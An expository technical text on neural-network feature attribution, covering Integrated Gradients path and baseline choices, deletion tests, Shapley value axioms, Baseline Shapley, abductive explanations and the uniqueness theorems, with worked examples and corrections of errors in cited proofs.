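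Kapishnikov and colleagues compared attribution methods by scoring how well their maps picked out image regions that people had marked, where 0.5 is chance. On an Inception network with a black baseline, the guided path raised the score from 0.655 to 0.712. On retinal scans for diabetic eye disease, it lowered the score from 0.833 to 0.619, but forcing the path to rejoin the straight line at 20 points raised it to 0.863. The best baseline also depended on the data. Replacing the black baseline with an average over two random ones raised the score of ordinary Integrated Gradients to 0.689 on the photographs but lowered it to 0.791 on the scans. An accurate attribution would score badly on this test if the network relied on the background rather than the regions people marked.

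Another test by Kapishnikov and colleagues uses loops that leave a photograph, pass through two random points and return. They define the true attribution as the average over all possible paths. In that average, each loop cancels with its reverse, so a closed loop's true attribution is zero for every pixel. Over 10,000 loops, the guided path reduced the squared error on Inception by about three quarters. But Green's theorem shows that a loop around a region where features interact can have non-zero attributions even when they are computed exactly, so the test measures closeness to the average that Kapishnikov and colleagues chose as the standard.

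Several other methods choose the path for its intermediate images. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a heavily blurred copy and gradually sharpens it, which fixes the baseline and the path together. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) review such methods in *FRInGe* and describe Manifold Integrated Gradients, which uses a generative model to find a shortest route through realistic images. The attribution then depends on the generative model as well as on the network under study. Geodesic Integrated Gradients needs no second model because it measures distance by how strongly the network responds to small changes in the input, and takes the shortest route by that measure.

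Martino and Tschiatschek's own method replaces the chosen baseline image with a chosen prediction that gives each of the $C$ classes probability $1/C$. The square roots of a prediction's probabilities are the coordinates of a point on a sphere, because their squares add up to 1. In Fisher–Rao geometry, the shortest route between two predictions is an arc of a great circle on that sphere. The algorithm starts at the photograph and alters it step by step so that the network's predictions roughly follow the arc, then adds up credit along the resulting path of images.

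The paper stresses that this geometry is canonical because, up to scale, it is the only one that meets a standard statistical invariance condition. This uniqueness applies to predictions and does not carry over to images, since many different images can produce the same prediction. Which images the algorithm passes through depends on its step sizes, its damping and its bias towards smooth changes. Completeness also holds only relative to the image where the algorithm stops, whose prediction may not be uniform. The paper also allows references other than the uniform prediction, such as a tie between two classes.

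Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, use a path that adds coarse structure before fine detail. They use singular value decomposition to write the difference between input and baseline as a sum of simple patterns, and add the largest patterns first. For any given number of patterns, the largest ones approximate the full difference most closely in squared error. In practice, the patterns are added over overlapping stretches of the path, and a setting controls the amount of overlap. At one extreme, they all enter together and the path is the straight line. Kim and colleagues say that this optimality justifies how they construct the path, not the faithfulness of the attributions, and that the straight line does not guarantee faithfulness either.

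*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* sounds like another route, but it stays on the straight line. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, pick baselines at random along that line and average the results. They prove that, for uniform sampling, this is the same as multiplying the slope at each point $t$ by $t$, so slopes near the original baseline count for less. For $x^2 y$ the attribution becomes

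$$a_x = \int_0^1 t \cdot 2t^2\,dt = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad a_y = \int_0^1 t \cdot t^2\,dt = \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

The credits add up to 3/4 instead of 1, so ordinary completeness no longer holds. This is because the output is now compared with its average along the line, which is 1/4.

Kamalov and colleagues prove that, in return, the weighting reduces the variance of an attribution to one third, assuming that the slopes contain independent random noise at each point. But for a linear model the weighting also halves the attribution itself, so the noise relative to the attribution rises by about 15%. Other recent proposals use optimal transport to choose the path or entropy to weight the alternatives.

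### Tests that need a baseline themselves

One way to choose among these options is to test them. In a deletion test, the experimenter replaces pixels in order from most to least credited and records how fast the output falls. The faster it falls, the better the attribution is judged to be. An insertion test starts with every pixel replaced and restores the original pixels in the same order. Both tests need replacement values for the pixels, and those values are themselves a baseline.

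In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) ran deletion tests on more than 15 attribution methods, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and a standard network, ResNet50. They tried replacing pixels with zero, the mean or median, local averages or shuffled neighbours, as well as adding noise and removing part of an image's frequency content. The ranking of the methods changed substantially depending on which of these they used, both on ResNet50 and on a vision transformer, a different type of network.

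The problem arises even in linear models. Take $F = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the input $(1, 4)$, where the output is 7. The plain gradient, $(3, 1)$, ranks $x_1$ first, while Gradient×Input, $(3, 4)$, ranks $x_2$ first. If the experimenter replaces features with 0, deleting $x_2$ first leaves outputs of 3 and then 0, while deleting $x_1$ first leaves 4 and then 0, so Gradient×Input scores better. Picard and colleagues prove that for every linear model with zero as the replacement, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients get the best possible score, as do Occlusion and RISE, two methods that hide parts of the image.

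They also claim that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad score best if the experimenter leaves each pixel in place and adds random noise between 0 and 1. On average this changes the output by half the pixel's weight, whatever the pixel's value, so only the weights matter. However, the proof seems to contain a sign error. Adding positive noise to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, so in the example changing $x_2$ first scores better (7.5 and then 9, against 8.5 and then 9). Subtracting the noise gives the result they state. With either sign, the best order depends on the weights alone, whereas with zero replacement it depended on the weights times the pixel values. Their broader conclusion, that the replacement can decide which method scores best, therefore still holds.

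If the experimenter replaces features with their values in $(0, 3)$ instead of zeros, deleting $x_1$ first leaves an output of 4 and then 3, while deleting $x_2$ first leaves 6 and then 3, so $x_1$ should rank first. Integrated Gradients ranks $x_1$ first with baseline $(0, 3)$, which gives $(3, 1)$, but ranks $x_2$ first with baseline $(0, 0)$, which gives $(3, 4)$. The second ranking was correct when the replacement was zero. For any linear model with weights $w_i$, replacing a feature with its baseline value lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - x_i')$. This is the credit that Integrated Gradients assigns with that baseline, so every baseline gets the best possible score on the test that uses it as the replacement.

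Sturmfels and colleagues saw signs of the same thing in a real network. In deletion tests on 1,000 correctly classified photographs, baselines drawn from the training data or from uniform noise outperformed most others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones. They asked whether uniform noise would gain in the same way from a test that used uniform noise, but did not run that test. A deletion test alone therefore can't justify a choice of baseline, because running the test already requires choosing what replaces the missing pixels.

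Picard and colleagues found much more stable rankings with insertion tests on ResNet50, but on average 80% of the insertion score came from images far from anything in the training data. Methods that quickly make the image resemble the training data again do well whatever the replacement is, which probably explains the stability. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, but the rankings of 12 methods still varied across 10 replacements.

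Picard and colleagues suggest that a good replacement should remove information without producing strange images, but none of the standard replacements they tested did both. When they filled an entire image with a replacement, the network still confidently predicted some class in most cases, so a replacement that looks empty to a person may still affect the network's prediction. Realistic replacements can also fail to remove information. For example, if a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, software that replaces the snow with a plausible background will generate snow again.

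Their solution is to compute an image for each network that brings the activity entering its last layer as close to zero as possible. This image offers a better trade-off than the standard replacements, and it differs greatly from one network to another. But it depends on activity inside the network, so two networks that compute the same function could have different images. Using the image as a baseline for Integrated Gradients could therefore break implementation invariance. The baseline would also have an advantage in any deletion test that used the same image as its replacement.

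## The Shapley value: a uniqueness proof and what it leaves open

We can avoid choosing a path by averaging over every order of changing the features, which gave each feature one half for $x^2 y$. Lloyd Shapley proposed the same average in 1953 for dividing what a group has earned together. He proved that it is the only division that meets a short list of conditions, and the proof shows what each condition does.

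### A game and four conditions

In game theory, a game consists of a set $N$ of $n$ players and a function $v$ that gives the amount $v(S)$ each group $S$ can earn by itself, with $v(\varnothing) = 0$. For an attribution, the players are features and $v$ is the value function. *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (Pintér, 2008) uses an example in which no player earns anything alone. Players 1 and 2 together earn 3, players 1 and 3 earn 1, players 2 and 3 earn 2, and all three earn 3.

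Suppose the players join one at a time and each receives the amount by which the group's earnings rise. Then the payments depend on the order:

| Order of joining | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The last row is the Shapley value. In general,

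$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is player $i$'s contribution to the group $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$, since those members can be ordered in $|S|!$ ways and the players after $i$ in $(n - |S| - 1)!$ ways.

The theorem concerns rules that assign payments to every game, and it imposes four conditions on them:

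- Efficiency: the payments add up to $v(N)$.
- Symmetry: two players who would add the same amount to every group containing neither of them receive the same payment.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any group receives nothing.
- Additivity: the payments in the game $v + w$ are the payments in $v$ plus the payments in $w$.

Efficiency is another name for completeness, and additivity is slightly weaker than linearity. Shapley's own list, which appears in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, has only three conditions because one of them combines efficiency with the dummy condition.

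### Why only one rule meets all four

The proof starts with very simple games. For any non-empty group $T$, the unanimity game $u_T$ pays 1 to every group that includes all of $T$ and 0 to every other group. In the game $c\,u_T$, where $c$ is any number, players outside $T$ never add anything, so they get 0 by the dummy condition. The members of $T$ are interchangeable, so they get equal payments by symmetry, and those payments add up to $c$ by efficiency. Each member of $T$ therefore gets $c/|T|$.

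The next step is to show that every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, and that only one set of weights works. We can find the weights by starting with the smallest groups. A single player's weight has to be what that player earns alone. A larger group's weight has to be what the group earns minus the weights of all the smaller groups inside it:

$$c_T = v(T) - \sum_{R \subsetneq T} c_R.$$

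In the example, the single players have weight 0 and the pairs have weights 3, 1 and 2. The weight of the full group is $3 - (3 + 1 + 2) = -3$, so

$$v = 3u_{\{1,2\}} + u_{\{1,3\}} + 2u_{\{2,3\}} - 3u_{\{1,2,3\}}.$$

By additivity, each player's share is the sum of its shares from the terms. Player 1 gets $\tfrac{3}{2}$ from the first term, $\tfrac{1}{2}$ from the second, nothing from the third and $-1$ from the last, for a total of 1. Player 2 gets $\tfrac{3}{2} + 1 - 1 = \tfrac{3}{2}$, and player 3 gets $\tfrac{1}{2} + 1 - 1 = \tfrac{1}{2}$. These are the averages in the table. The same steps work for any game, so at most one rule can meet the four conditions. The average over orders meets all four, so it is the only rule that does.

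The proof uses unanimity games even if we only care about one game $v$, so the theorem can fail for a class of games that is too small. Pintér points out that it holds for monotone games, where adding players never lowers a group's earnings, but not for strictly monotone games, where every extra player raises them. Strictly monotone games have no dummies, so the dummy condition never applies, and giving each player $v(N)/n$ also satisfies all the conditions.

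### What each condition rules out

Casajus (2012), in *Topics in Cooperative Game Theory*, shows that none of the conditions is redundant by giving, for each one, a rule that breaks it and keeps the other three. Giving every player $v(N)/n$ breaks only the dummy condition. Dividing $v(N)$ equally among the players who aren't dummies breaks only additivity. Suppose player 1 earns 1 alone in one game and player 2 adds nothing, while in another game the two earn 1 but only together. This rule gives $(1, 0)$ in the first game and $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2})$ in the second, which add up to $(\tfrac{3}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2})$. But neither player is a dummy in the combined game, so the rule gives $(1, 1)$ there.

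Without symmetry, one could always add the players in the order 1, 2, 3, which pays $(0, 3, 0)$ in Pintér's example. One could also draw the order at random with any fixed probabilities and pay each player their average contribution. If we also require that nobody receives a negative payment in a monotone game, these random-order values are the only rules left. The Shapley value is the one with all orders equally likely. Unequal probabilities may be reasonable for attributions, since an analyst who knows that one feature causes another might want to add the cause first.

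*Value Theory Without Efficiency* (Dubey, Neyman and Weber, 1979) drops efficiency but keeps linearity and symmetry. It also requires that no player receive a negative amount in a monotone game, and that a player who adds the same amount to every group receive that amount. The paper calls the rules that meet these conditions semivalues and proves that, for rules covering games of every finite size, there is exactly one semivalue for each probability distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1. To compute a player's semivalue, draw a number $t$ from the distribution, include each of the other players independently with probability $t$, and average the amount the player adds to the resulting group over all such draws.

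If every $t$ is equally likely, the result is the Shapley value, which Dubey and colleagues show is the only efficient semivalue. If $t$ is always $\tfrac{1}{2}$, every group of other players is equally likely and the result is the Banzhaf value. In Pintér's example, the Banzhaf value gives the players 1.25, 1.75 and 0.75, which add up to 3.75, although they earn only 3, so it would be useless for sharing out money. But Dubey and colleagues note that efficiency is a natural requirement for fair division, not for describing a player's prospects in a game. Similarly, someone who only wants to rank a network's features may not need credits that add up to the output.

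### Young's alternative to additivity

Additivity is the hardest of the four conditions to justify in general. Université Paris-Dauphine's *The Shapley value* defends it for games that represent expected payoffs or the costs of separate services, but notes that in other cases, behaviour in the combined game may be unrelated to behaviour in either original game. For attributions, additivity is plausible when a model's output is the average of several smaller models' outputs.

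Young (1985), in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games*, uses neither additivity nor the dummy condition. He replaces them with monotonicity, which requires that if a game changes so that a player's contribution to every group rises or stays the same, that player's payment does not fall. He proves that only the Shapley value satisfies monotonicity, symmetry and efficiency. Monotonicity implies that a player whose contributions are the same in two games must receive the same payment in both, since the payment can't fall when going from either game to the other.

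Pintér's proof of Young's theorem uses this consequence to turn any game step by step into one where all players are interchangeable. To find player 2's payment in his example, we first raise what players 1 and 3 earn together from 1 to 2, and what all three earn from 3 to 4. Player 2 still adds 2 when joining players 1 and 3, and adds the same as before to every other group, so player 2's payment can't change. This step makes players 1 and 2 interchangeable. We then lower what players 1 and 2 earn together from 3 to 2, and what all three earn from 4 to 3. This leaves player 3's contributions unchanged and makes all three players interchangeable.

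In this last game, symmetry and efficiency give each player 1. Player 3 must therefore also get 1 in the game before it, where players 1 and 2 share the remaining 3 equally. Player 2 gets 1.5 there, and so also gets 1.5 in the original game, as in the table.

The assumptions of this proof follow from Shapley's conditions. Casajus shows that additivity and dummy together imply that a player's payment depends only on that player's own contributions. If player $i$ makes the same contributions in $v$ and $w$, then $i$ is a dummy in $v - w$ and gets 0 there. By additivity, $i$'s payments in $v$ and $w$ are therefore equal.

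Young's version still requires symmetry. In the 2017 paper that introduced SHAP, Lundberg and Lee claimed that symmetry follows from their other conditions, which correspond to efficiency, dummy and monotonicity. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, refute this with the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$, where every feature is 1 in the input but almost always 0 in the data. Adding the features in the fixed order $x_1, x_2, x_3$ meets all three conditions and gives practically all the credit to $x_3$, whereas the Shapley value gives each feature about a third.

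### A network is not yet a game

Both theorems start from a game, but a network is a function that needs a value for every feature, so computing $v(S)$ requires deciding what to give the network in place of the features outside $S$. Sundararajan and Najmi object that people who appeal to Shapley's theorem usually skip this decision. The theorem gives one answer for each value function, but researchers use many value functions and get very different results.

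Three of them are common. The simplest replaces the missing features with their values in a baseline $x'$:

$$v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{N \setminus S}).$$

Another draws the replacements at random from a distribution $D$ of inputs and averages the outputs, without regard to the features already present:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\bigl[f(x_S;\, x'_{N \setminus S})\bigr].$$

A conditional expectation averages only over inputs that agree with $x$ on the features in $S$:

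$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\bigl[f(x') \mid x'_S = x_S\bigr].$$

The original definition of SHAP uses conditional expectations, but practical versions such as KernelSHAP usually treat the features as independent. With any of the three, $v(\varnothing)$ may not be 0. This is harmless because subtracting $v(\varnothing)$ from every $v(S)$ leaves all contributions unchanged, as *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) notes.

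The random replacements and the conditional expectation differ when features depend on each other. For example, the model $f = x_1$ ignores its second feature, $x_2$, which in this case always equals $x_1$. Both are 0 half the time and 1 half the time, and the input is $(1, 1)$.

| Features present | Conditional expectation | Independent replacement |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
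| $x_2$ only | 1 | 1/2 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

With conditional expectations, learning that $x_2 = 1$ reveals that $x_1 = 1$, so either feature alone raises the expected output to 1. Whichever feature comes first adds $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and the other adds nothing, so the attribution is $(\tfrac{1}{4}, \tfrac{1}{4})$. With independent replacement, $x_2$ never changes the average output and $x_1$ always adds $\tfrac{1}{2}$, so the attribution is $(\tfrac{1}{2}, 0)$.

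Both attributions satisfy all of Shapley's conditions, because the conditions apply to the game $v$. The feature $x_2$ is a dummy in the model $f$ but not in the conditional game. The same ambiguity affects every condition that mentions a function. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that people naturally read the conditions as statements about the model, which is what they want explained.

They also say that conditional expectations can violate linearity, but their example doesn't show this. It uses the models $y^2$ and $x$ on data where $x$ and $y$ are related. They compute the credits for $y^2$ as if $y$ were the only feature, but compute those for $y^2 + x$ with both features included. With both features included throughout, $y$ gets 11.25 for $y^2$, 2 for $x$ and 13.25 for the sum, as linearity requires. The example does violate dummy again, because $y$ gets 2 for the model $x$, which ignores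 it.

Random replacement can itself be done in more than one way. For $f = x_1 x_2$ with the same copied features and input, one can draw both replacements from the same example, so that they are always equal, or draw each separately. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the average output is $\tfrac{1}{2}$ in the first case and $\tfrac{1}{4}$ in the second. The total credit is therefore $\tfrac{1}{2}$ or $\tfrac{3}{4}$, and each feature gets $\tfrac{1}{4}$ or $\tfrac{3}{8}$.

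### True to the model or true to the data

People often describe the choice between independent replacement and conditional expectations as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data. Audits give a clear reason to be true to the model. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that even if a lender has kept a prohibited feature out of its decisions, conditional expectations may still give that feature a lot of credit, which would lead an auditor to believe that the model uses it. Their linear model for predicting the progression of diabetes used only 3 of 10 features, but conditional expectations also gave credit to the other 7.

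Conditional expectations are also hard to estimate. If no other patient in the data has exactly the same blood pressure as this patient, or the same value of any other feature, fixing any one feature leaves only this patient to average over. The first feature in each order then gets all the credit, so averaging over all orders gives every feature an equal share, whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi found that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to cause this. Averaging over patients with similar values helps, but the credits then depend on how similar the patients have to be.

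Even when the distribution is known exactly, the credits depend on which other features are in the dataset. If someone adds another copy of $x_1$ that the model also ignores, $x_1$'s credit falls from $\tfrac{1}{4}$ to $\tfrac{1}{6}$.

The argument for being true to the data is that independent replacement can run the model on inputs that never occur, such as $(0, 1)$ in the copied-feature example. This does no harm if the model is a simple formula, but a network has not been trained on impossible combinations, so its outputs there may be more or less arbitrary, and they still affect the credits. Independent replacement also gives different attributions, $(\tfrac{1}{2}, 0)$ and $(0, \tfrac{1}{2})$, to the models $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2$, which agree on every input that can occur. Conditional expectations give $(\tfrac{1}{4}, \tfrac{1}{4})$ for both.

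The lending example can also support using conditional expectations. Suppose $x_2$ records membership of a protected group and $x_1$ is a postcode that reveals it perfectly. Independent replacement gives group membership no credit, correctly indicating that the model doesn't use it directly. But an auditor worried about discrimination by proxy wants to know whether the decisions track group membership. Conditional expectations show that they do, but not whether the model uses group membership directly or through the postcode.

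Independent replacement is better for finding out which inputs the network responds to, and conditional expectations are better for finding out which features carry information about its output. To explain what a particular network does, I expect we will more often need to know which inputs it responds to, though independent replacement can still produce impossible inputs.

### Baseline Shapley

Sundararajan and Najmi propose stating the conditions directly in terms of the model, the input and the baseline, so that the theorem covers the choice of value function too. The resulting method, which they call Baseline Shapley, applies Shapley's formula to the first of the three value functions, the one that takes the values of missing features from a baseline.

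Shapley's four conditions, restated for models, are no longer enough. A feature can now take any value between its baseline and its actual value, and infinitely many methods meet all four. Sundararajan and Najmi add two more:

- Affine scale invariance: changing a feature's units or zero point doesn't change the credits, so a temperature gets the same credit in Celsius and Fahrenheit.
- Demand monotonicity: if the model's output never falls as a feature rises, then raising that feature in the input must not lower its credit.

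They prove that, under some technical assumptions, Baseline Shapley is the only method that meets every condition on the list. Their final statement leaves out efficiency, but the result needs it, because a method that gives every feature zero credit meets all the other conditions. The earlier theorem they rely on includes it.

That theorem comes from the economics of sharing costs, where the baseline is zero, no feature is negative and the function never decreases. The proof converts any attribution problem to this form. It uses scale invariance to shift each feature so that its baseline is zero, and to reverse its sign if necessary. It then adds a linear function steep enough to make the model non-decreasing, and uses linearity to subtract that function's credits at the end. The sum and the linear function are both cost-sharing problems, for which the earlier theorem allows only one answer.

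For the model $f = x_1$, Baseline Shapley gives $x_2$ zero credit with every baseline, so the ambiguity about copied features disappears. But the credit for $x_1$ at the input $(1, 1)$ is 1 with baseline $(0, 0)$ and 0 with baseline $(1, 1)$. Sundararajan and Najmi see some advantage in being able to choose the baseline. A lender could use one with the applicant's own age, so that the explanation credits only things the applicant can change. Where no baseline is an obvious choice, they suggest averaging over random ones.

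The two added conditions are also open to dispute. Integrated Gradients, the continuous counterpart of the Shapley value, meets every listed condition except demand monotonicity. Someone who doesn't insist on demand monotonicity therefore has no reason from this theorem to prefer Baseline Shapley.

### Minimal sufficient sets

Logical explanations don't use baselines or distributions. They give a set of features rather than numbers. The values of these features guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. The set must be minimal, so removing any feature from it would break the guarantee. Computer scientists call such a set an abductive explanation. Finding one is computationally hard for most kinds of model, but checking the definition on a small example is easy.

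Take a model that outputs 1 when $x_1$ or $x_2$ is 1, and the input $(1, 1)$. The value of $x_1$ alone guarantees the output, and so does the value of $x_2$, so there are two minimal sufficient sets, $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2\}$. Reporting only $\{x_1\}$ would be correct but would give no hint that $x_2$ matters. Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, therefore combine all the minimal sets into one score per feature. They give three ways of doing it and prove that each is the only one that meets its own list of conditions:

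- The Holler–Packel index counts the minimal sets that contain the feature.
- The Deegan–Packel index also counts them, but a set of $k$ features counts for only $1/k$.
- The Responsibility index is $1/k$, where $k$ is the size of the smallest minimal set that contains the feature.

All three give $(1, 1)$ in this example, but they can disagree when the sets differ in size. Suppose a lender approves anyone with large savings, and anyone with a job and either a guarantor or a long credit history. For an applicant with all four, the minimal sets are {job, guarantor}, {job, credit history} and {savings}. The last row of the table gives the Shapley value for the game in which $v(S)$ is 1 if the features in $S$ guarantee approval and 0 otherwise.

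| Rule | Job | Guarantor | Credit history | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holler–Packel | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deegan–Packel | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 7/12 |

The job ranks first under Holler–Packel, ties with savings under Deegan–Packel, and ranks below savings under the other two. The first two indices differ in only one condition. Both treat interchangeable features alike, give zero to features in no minimal set, and never lower a feature's score when it gains further minimal sets. But under Deegan–Packel, the scores must add up to the number of minimal sets (3 here), so each set has one unit to share among its members. Under Holler–Packel, they must add up to the total size of the sets (5 here), so each member of a set gets a whole unit. The index already produces that total, so it's hard to see why anyone would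 require it unless they already wanted to count sets.

The Responsibility index has a different monotonicity condition, which depends only on the size of the smallest set containing a feature. This is why the job does not get a higher score for combining with either a guarantor or a credit history.

The Shapley value violates the monotonicity condition behind the first two indices. If the lender stopped approving people for their savings alone, the minimal sets containing the job would stay the same, but the job's Shapley value would rise from $\tfrac{1}{4}$ to $\tfrac{2}{3}$. Whether that is a fault depends on whether a job should count for less when the applicant could have got the loan without it.

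## Conditions that single out Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients meets all but one of the conditions that single out Baseline Shapley, and other lists of conditions single out Integrated Gradients. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published the formula for games with infinitely many players, each too small to matter alone, in 1974, long before it was used on networks. Economists later used it to divide costs, and the theorems that people apply to networks come from that work. Adapting them to networks was harder than it first seemed, and the original uniqueness claim for Integrated Gradients was false.

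### Friedman's theorem and why it did not transfer

In a cost-sharing problem, $x_i$ is the amount of a service that participant $i$ demands, and $F(x)$ is the cost of meeting every demand. In 2004 Eric Friedman proved a theorem about rules that divide this cost without charging anyone a negative amount. It applies to smooth cost functions with $F(0) = 0$ that never fall when a demand rises. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) restate his result that such a rule satisfies completeness, dummy and additivity if and only if it is an average of monotone path methods. A path is monotone if no feature reverses direction on the way from the baseline to the input. The theorem has to include averages because an average of two path methods also satisfies all three conditions. Integrated Gradients uses one monotone path, and the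 Shapley value for $n$ features averages over the $n!$ paths that change one feature at a time.

Sundararajan and colleagues cited Friedman's theorem for the claim that path methods are the only attributions that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They gave no separate proof, but remarked that cost sharing is mathematically the same problem with the baseline fixed at zero. However, the theorem assumes that attributions are never negative, and a network's attributions must be allowed to be negative because its output can fall as a feature rises.

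Lundstrom and colleagues give a small counterexample. Take $F = x_1 x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,0)$, and follow the path

$$(0,0) \to (0,1) \to (1,1) \to (1,0).$$

Raising $x_2$ first has no effect, because $x_1$ is still 0. Raising $x_1$ then adds 1 to the output, and lowering $x_2$ back to 0 subtracts 1, so the attribution is $(1, -1)$. This path method satisfies all four conditions, even though it gives $x_2$ a nonzero attribution when $x_2$ has the same value in the baseline and the input. Every monotone path between these points keeps $x_2$ at 0 and gives $(0, 0)$, so no average of monotone paths can give $(1, -1)$.

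Requiring the attribution to be independent of the features' units doesn't single out Integrated Gradients. The 2020 paper that introduced Blur Integrated Gradients claimed that it would, but Lundstrom and colleagues found another path that meets this requirement. The path goes once around the edge of the unit square and then along the diagonal, and it stretches to fit any baseline and input. For $x_1 x_2^2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, it gives the attribution $(-\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{5}{3})$.

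The claim might hold if it allowed averages of any paths, including non-monotone ones. Nobody had proved or refuted that version when Lundstrom and colleagues wrote, and it would at least need a limit on path length. Each clockwise lap of the unit square adds $(1, -1)$ to the attribution for $x_1 x_2$, so an average over paths with more and more laps may not converge.

Linearity and dummy do guarantee the weaker property that a feature's credit depends only on how the output changes with that feature. The argument is the same one that showed in the last section that a player's payment depends only on that player's own contributions, with slopes in place of contributions.

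### Non-decreasing positivity

Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding a condition they call non-decreasing positivity. If the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values, no feature may receive negative credit. For $x_1 x_2$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$ the output never falls, so the attribution $(1, -1)$ breaks the condition. The attribution $(2, -1)$ in the earlier example $x^2 y$, which came from a path that overshot its endpoint, also breaks it.

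With this condition added, the methods that remain are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. The proof reduces the problem to cost sharing by nearly the same steps that Sundararajan and Najmi used for Baseline Shapley. It adds a linear function to make the model non-decreasing. Non-decreasing positivity then guarantees that no credit is negative, so Friedman's theorem applies.

Sundararajan and Najmi's reduction lacks this guarantee. They state it for any method that satisfies linearity and scale invariance. Lundstrom and colleagues give a counterexample for a model with one feature, the method that reports $F(x') - F(x)$, which is the change in output with the wrong sign. This method satisfies both conditions but gives negative credit wherever the output rises, so it does not reduce to a valid cost-sharing method. Sundararajan and Najmi's reduction therefore also needs non-decreasing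 positivity.

For input features, the new condition is hard to reject. If no step from the baseline towards a patient's actual values lowers the predicted risk, it would be strange to report that her blood pressure lowered it. But accepting the condition doesn't decide between Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value, because both satisfy it as averages of attributions along monotone paths.

### Symmetry leaves many paths

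Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line by appealing to symmetry. Two features are symmetric if swapping them never changes the output. If two symmetric features have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input, they must receive equal credit.

Their proof starts with a path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ that strays from the diagonal, with $x_1$ ahead of $x_2$ on some stretch. Both features equal $a$ at the start of the stretch and $b$ at the end. One can build a model that equals $x_1 x_2$ on this stretch and is constant before and after it. On the stretch, the model's slope in $x_1$ is $x_2$, the smaller value, and its slope in $x_2$ is $x_1$, the larger. Both features change by the same amount, so $x_2$ gets more credit than $x_1$, which breaks symmetry.

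This proof works only when the features start at equal values and end at equal values. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, noticed that symmetry does not constrain the path in any other case. A method can therefore use the straight line when the condition applies and any other path when it doesn't. They concede that such a method is artificial and see no reason to prefer it, but it refutes the uniqueness claim. Their example has a small flaw. They say its paths are monotone, but on the path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,3)$ the first coordinate is $4t^2 - 3t$, which falls below zero before rising to 1.

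Lundstrom and Razaviyayn supply an example that really is monotone, for features between 0 and 1:

$$\gamma_i(t) = x_i' + (x_i - x_i')\, t^{(x_i - x_i')^2}.$$

This path is a straight line if both features change by the same amount. From $(0,0)$ to $(1, \tfrac{1}{2})$, it is the curve $(t, \tfrac{1}{2} t^{1/4})$, along which $x_2$ rises early. For the function $x_1 x_2$, this curve gives the attributions $(\tfrac{2}{5}, \tfrac{1}{10})$, whereas Integrated Gradients gives $(\tfrac{1}{4}, \tfrac{1}{4})$.

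A stronger form of symmetry requires that swapping the two features' values in both the baseline and the input also swap their credits. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that this still does not single out Integrated Gradients. A method can meet the condition by using the straight line everywhere except from $(1,0)$ to $(2,1)$, where its path goes through $(2,0)$, and from $(0,1)$ to $(1,2)$, where its path is the mirror image, through $(0,2)$.

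The guided path from the section on baselines and paths is a practical example. Kapishnikov and colleagues prove that it preserves symmetry, even though it is not straight. But the path depends on the network, so the method is not linear. With baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, it gives $(1, 0)$ for $x^2 y$ and $(0, 2)$ for $2xy^2$. For the sum of the two models, $x$ has the smaller slope and moves first, so the attribution is $(0, 3)$ instead of $(1, 2)$. Any path that depends on the network can break linearity in this way. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, argue that straight paths can lead to flawed attributions, and replace them with shortest paths under a distance derived from the network's own slopes. The uniqueness theorems do not cover methods whose paths depend on the network, so people who care little about linearity can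 prefer such methods without contradicting them.

### How scale invariance closes the gap

Affine scale invariance, one of the conditions that single out Baseline Shapley, requires the credits to stay the same when a feature's units or zero point change. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that Integrated Gradients is the only monotone path method that satisfies both this condition and symmetry.

Each feature that changes between the baseline and the input can be rescaled so that its baseline value is 0 and its input value is 1. These features then share the same start and end values, so the symmetry argument applies to every pair of them and forces the path onto the diagonal. Converting back to the original units turns the diagonal into the straight line from baseline to input.

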